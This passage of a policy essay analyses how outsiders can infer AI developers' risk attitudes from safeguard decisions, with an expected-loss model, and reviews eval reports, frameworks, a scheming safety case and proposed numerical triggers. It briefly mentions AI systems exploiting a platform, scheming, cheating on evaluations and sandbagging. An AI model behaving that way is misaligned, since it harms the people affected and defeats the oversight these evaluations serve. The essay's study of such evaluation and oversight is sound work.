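The meaning of the threshold also changed shortly before the June decision. In April, CB-2 applied to systems that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams of experts. The May version required that a system could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification. Mythos 5 might not have met the older threshold either, since the June statement doesn't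 say that the help would extend to such destructive weapons. But the new wording seems more demanding, so readers can't attribute the judgement entirely to Anthropic's evidence or caution.

### Several reasons for the same choice

In the running case, suppose an evaluator puts the chance of the capability at 6% and gives up 8 units for safeguards. She may be averse to uncertainty, or she may expect a larger loss than the 100 units we assumed. With a loss of 100 units, the expected loss from ordinary release is 6, so she appears to accept a premium of at least 2. If she thinks the loss would be 150 units, her expected loss is 9, and the safeguards would be worth 8 even to someone with no aversion to uncertainty. The same is true for any loss above about 133 units.

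We can write the choice as an inequality. She chooses safeguards if

pL + a + r > c

Here *p* is her probability, *L* is the loss if the capability is present, *a* is her premium for risk and uncertainty, *r* is any other benefit of the safeguards, such as a better reputation, and *c* is their cost. An outsider can infer from a decision only that the left side was larger. The values in each row of this table would lead to the same decision.

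| Possible reason | Probability | Loss | Cost of safeguards | Other benefit | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to risk or uncertainty | 6% | 100 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| A larger loss | 6% | 150 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| A higher private estimate | 10% | 100 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheaper safeguards | 6% | 100 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Reputation | 6% | 100 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Only the first row requires any premium. Even there, it could be ordinary risk aversion.

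Developers plausibly make many precautionary classifications because the safeguards are cheap. A company that already runs filters and monitors for one system can apply them to the next at a much lower cost. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for systems past CB-1. Its decision to keep using them is weaker evidence of its attitude to risk than its decision to introduce them was.

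A developer's concern for its reputation is hard to separate from its caution because the same events affect both. OpenAI's August statements followed an incident in which its systems had exploited the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. In its 18 August post, OpenAI said that the incident and the evidence about Astra had both added urgency to its work on safeguards, although Astra was not involved in the incident. The incident may have raised OpenAI's estimate of what its systems could do, made the company more averse to uncertainty, or increased the damage that a further failure would do to its reputation, any of which would lead to stricter controls.

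Commercial pressure can make a cautious company appear more willing to take risks than it is. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. Safety experts were divided over this change when Fortune (2025) reported it. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the decision. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers the protections on other companies' systems when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

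Suppose half of the harm in the running case would happen anyway because a rival has released a similar system. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent a loss of only 50 units, or 3 in expectation at a probability of 6%. An evaluator with a premium of 4 units, higher than the apparent premium in the original example, would still refuse to pay 8 units for safeguards. An outsider who didn't know about the rival might conclude that she was indifferent to uncertainty.

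A decision can also reflect an older choice. In August 2026, OpenAI applied extra controls to Astra under a rule it had written 16 months earlier for systems approaching the Critical level. The people who followed the rule might have been more or less cautious if they had been free to choose.

A company's decision isn't necessarily any one person's choice, and the same people could reach different decisions under different voting rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment, but the board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case depends heavily on comparisons with rivals.

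### What a developer would have to publish

A developer could rule out several of these explanations by recording its probability estimate before it chose the safeguards. The record would need to show whether the estimate already included the chance of an invalid test, since a reader might otherwise mistake that adjustment for aversion. It would also need to state the loss and the cost of each option, including lost sales, in the same units. These figures could be ranges. If the developer put the probability between 5% and 7%, the loss between 80 and 110 units and the cost of safeguards at 8 units, its expected loss could not exceed 7.7 units. Choosing safeguards would then imply a premium or some other benefit.

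The company could borrow the idea of a matching probability to isolate decision-makers' attitudes to unknown probabilities. Before seeing the test results, each decision-maker would answer a question such as "If you knew the exact chance that this system had the capability, how high would it have to be for you to accept these safeguards?" Suppose one of them says 8%, then sees inconclusive results, puts the chance at 6% and chooses the safeguards anyway. She has treated an uncertain 6% like a known chance of at least 8%, which is evidence of aversion to uncertainty. If she had said 5%, she would have chosen the safeguards at a known 6% too, so her decision would not be evidence of that aversion.

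The size of the loss, the price of the safeguards and ordinary risk aversion affect both of her choices, so they mostly cancel out. Reputation may not cancel out, because the public might blame a company more for releasing a system it knew to be risky than for releasing one whose risk it had misjudged. The question about the known chance is also hypothetical, so her answer may not match what she would do.

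The company should publish the same information for systems it released with ordinary safeguards. If it used ordinary safeguards at a recorded estimate of 4% and stronger ones at 6%, with similar stakes, its threshold for using the stronger ones lies between the two. A list of only the precautionary decisions would give just an upper limit on that threshold.

Collecting each decision-maker's answer separately, before the group discusses the case, would help distinguish personal attitudes from the effects of deciding as a group. The company would also need to say what it would have done if no competitor had a similar system.

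Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this. The company publishes one every three to six months and says the first, from February 2026, goes beyond the analysis in its system cards. Its policy requires it to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it relies partly on the argument that rivals create the same risk anyway, it must also explain how its systems compare with theirs. But it can meet these requirements without giving figures for the probability or severity of harm.

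### Results without an argument

Outsiders often can't assess a developer's attitude because they can't tell how the developer reached its belief. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they usually gave scores and a conclusion but did not explain how the scores led to the conclusion.

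OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of its o3 system. O3 did well on the first, which OpenAI described as approaching saturation, and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its systems were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It may have had good reasons, such as a belief that laboratory skill matters more than knowledge, but it did not give them or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

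Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human results. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

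Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak capability elicitation. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on some research-engineering tasks when Anthropic tested it, but it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the system several attempts and got about 0.72. The system had not changed, so readers need to know which scoring method the company considers relevant to the danger.

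Stein-Perlman mainly asks each company to report its results, explain its interpretation and say what would change its mind. One commenter objected that his criticism was circular because nobody has established what a good evaluation is. But a company can do what he asks without a shared standard, even if its critics would have used a different threshold.

These examples come from 2025, and the companies' reports have changed since then. The newer problem is that systems do too well on the tests. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the system saturated many concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls. MCNAIR's independent review of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 found that most of Anthropic's case for placing it below CB-2 depended on red-teaming, in which the system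 failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance.

Such failures are relevant evidence, since a novel weapon would require those abilities. But they are harder for an outsider to reproduce than a test score, and they depend more on who did the testing. Kaur's calculations showed why the evaluator would want to know how often the same red-teamers succeed with a system that has the capability.

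A correct decision doesn't prove that the process was sound, so an evaluator who considers only whether she agrees with a developer's decisions can miss problems in how it makes them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 safeguards but thought the process behind it "is breaking down" and might not lead to the right decision for Opus 5.

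### A closer review of one argument

A fuller explanation gives reviewers more to examine. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), six people spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months. They praised its unusually clear argument and the decision to publish the tests.

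The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind's safety case had affected the decision to deploy the system or was only a research exercise. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, between 100 and 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Two companies could agree on the evidence and the probability but make different decisions because they define severe harm differently.

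The reviewers also questioned the theory that a system would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. They pointed to two failures that involved no deception: a single faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger. Its estimated losses were at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, whereas Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. It shows that one accepted change to important software can do severe damage, although not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had the access or inclination to make one. The reviewers had found a possible misspecification, because harm may not require stealth at all. More tests of the system's stealth wouldn't answer that objection.

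### The developers' reasons for saying less

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of where a system failed to help with a weapon could show an attacker which problems are left to solve. OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic's policy lists those grounds as well as legal duties and personal privacy.

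Developers have a stronger case for keeping test questions and transcripts secret than for keeping the outline of their reasoning secret. A company could state that its panel put the probability at 6%, that the figure depended mainly on expert red-teaming, and that two successes in a particular test would have doubled it. This would barely help someone trying to make a pathogen, though attackers might learn from it which system to try first.

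Anthropic requires at least one external review when a report covers a system capable of automating AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the conclusion. The reviewer receives a version with only legally necessary redactions and publishes comments on the reasoning and on whether the public redactions were reasonable. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

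The other defence is that judgement can't be reduced to a formula. A fixed score can become obsolete within months, and developers may train their systems on the skills it measures. Anthropic found that listing safeguards for future systems was "overly rigid". This is a strong argument against letting one score decide a release, especially since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with the treatment of cheating.

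But a company can use judgement and still record the result. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave numerical estimates and reasons for Murray and colleagues' risk model, although the subject was at least as uncertain. The company would still use judgement to decide on a release, but if it released one system with a recorded risk estimate of 6% and later released a similar one at 15%, reviewers could ask what had changed.

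### Audits of the frameworks

In 2025 the research group SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

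The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its methods. The auditors also scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. The 54% figure is more informative because reaching it would not require any company to do anything its competitors have not already promised.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The auditors point out that without a stated tolerance, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders will struggle to notice if standards weaken. This is the same problem as inferring an evaluator's attitude from her decision to pay 8 units. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make the problem worse because almost any decision is compatible with them.

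Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that fall short of critical, but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly found that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were heading in a good direction but that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

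### Numerical triggers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want companies to adopt common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. Companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI defines its High cyber threshold by what a system can do, while Google DeepMind uses the additional harm that would result, so the same system could reach one threshold and not the other. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category in February 2026, so readers can't infer anything about the company's caution from the lack of a cyber classification for one of its systems.

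Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the expected harm that AI adds each year through misuse. They calculate yearly harm much as Murray and colleagues do, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and multiply the difference by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a system the public can use through an online interface, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the system. If restricted access had a factor of 0.2, an invented figure, a system that would add $2 billion of harm through public access would add $400 million.

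This method would force a company to state more of its assumptions, but the numbers are not ready to use. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors themselves to illustrate it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to calculate a defensible limit. For automated AI research, they propose watching for a break in the rate of AI progress instead.

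A limit on expected harm doesn't specify how to treat the width of that interval. Suppose a system would raise the cost of cybercrime by 0.15%, again an invented figure, and the limit is $1 billion a year. The central estimate of added harm is $750 million, which is below the limit, but the top of the interval is $1.5 billion. A developer could decide in advance which figure counts by adopting a percentile-based trigger. If it promised to act whenever the 95th percentile of its estimate exceeded the limit, it would have to act in this case.

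A high percentile isn't always stricter than the mean. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, at least three quarters of the simulated values fell below the mean, so a trigger at the 75th percentile would have been less strict than one based on the mean.

Choosing a high percentile does not necessarily show that a developer is averse to uncertainty. Suppose exceeding the limit means a loss of 100 units and safeguards cost 8. A developer that only wants to minimise expected loss should act if the chance of exceeding the limit is above 8%, which is the same as acting when the 92nd percentile is above the limit. If the safeguards cost 12 units, it should use the 88th percentile. A developer that chose the 97.5th percentile might be averse to uncertainty, or might think the loss is 40 times the cost of safeguards.

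Percentile triggers work best for quantities such as yearly damage or a time horizon. They don't suit a yes-or-no question such as whether a system has a capability, because a probability such as 6% already includes the evaluator's uncertainty. They also account only for the uncertainties that the developer has included in its distribution. An interval that reflects the sample of tasks but leaves out sandbagging will be too narrow, and a developer could avoid a trigger by leaving out a source of uncertainty. The developer's promise would need to name the uncertainties that the interval must include, and an outside reviewer would have to check that it included them.
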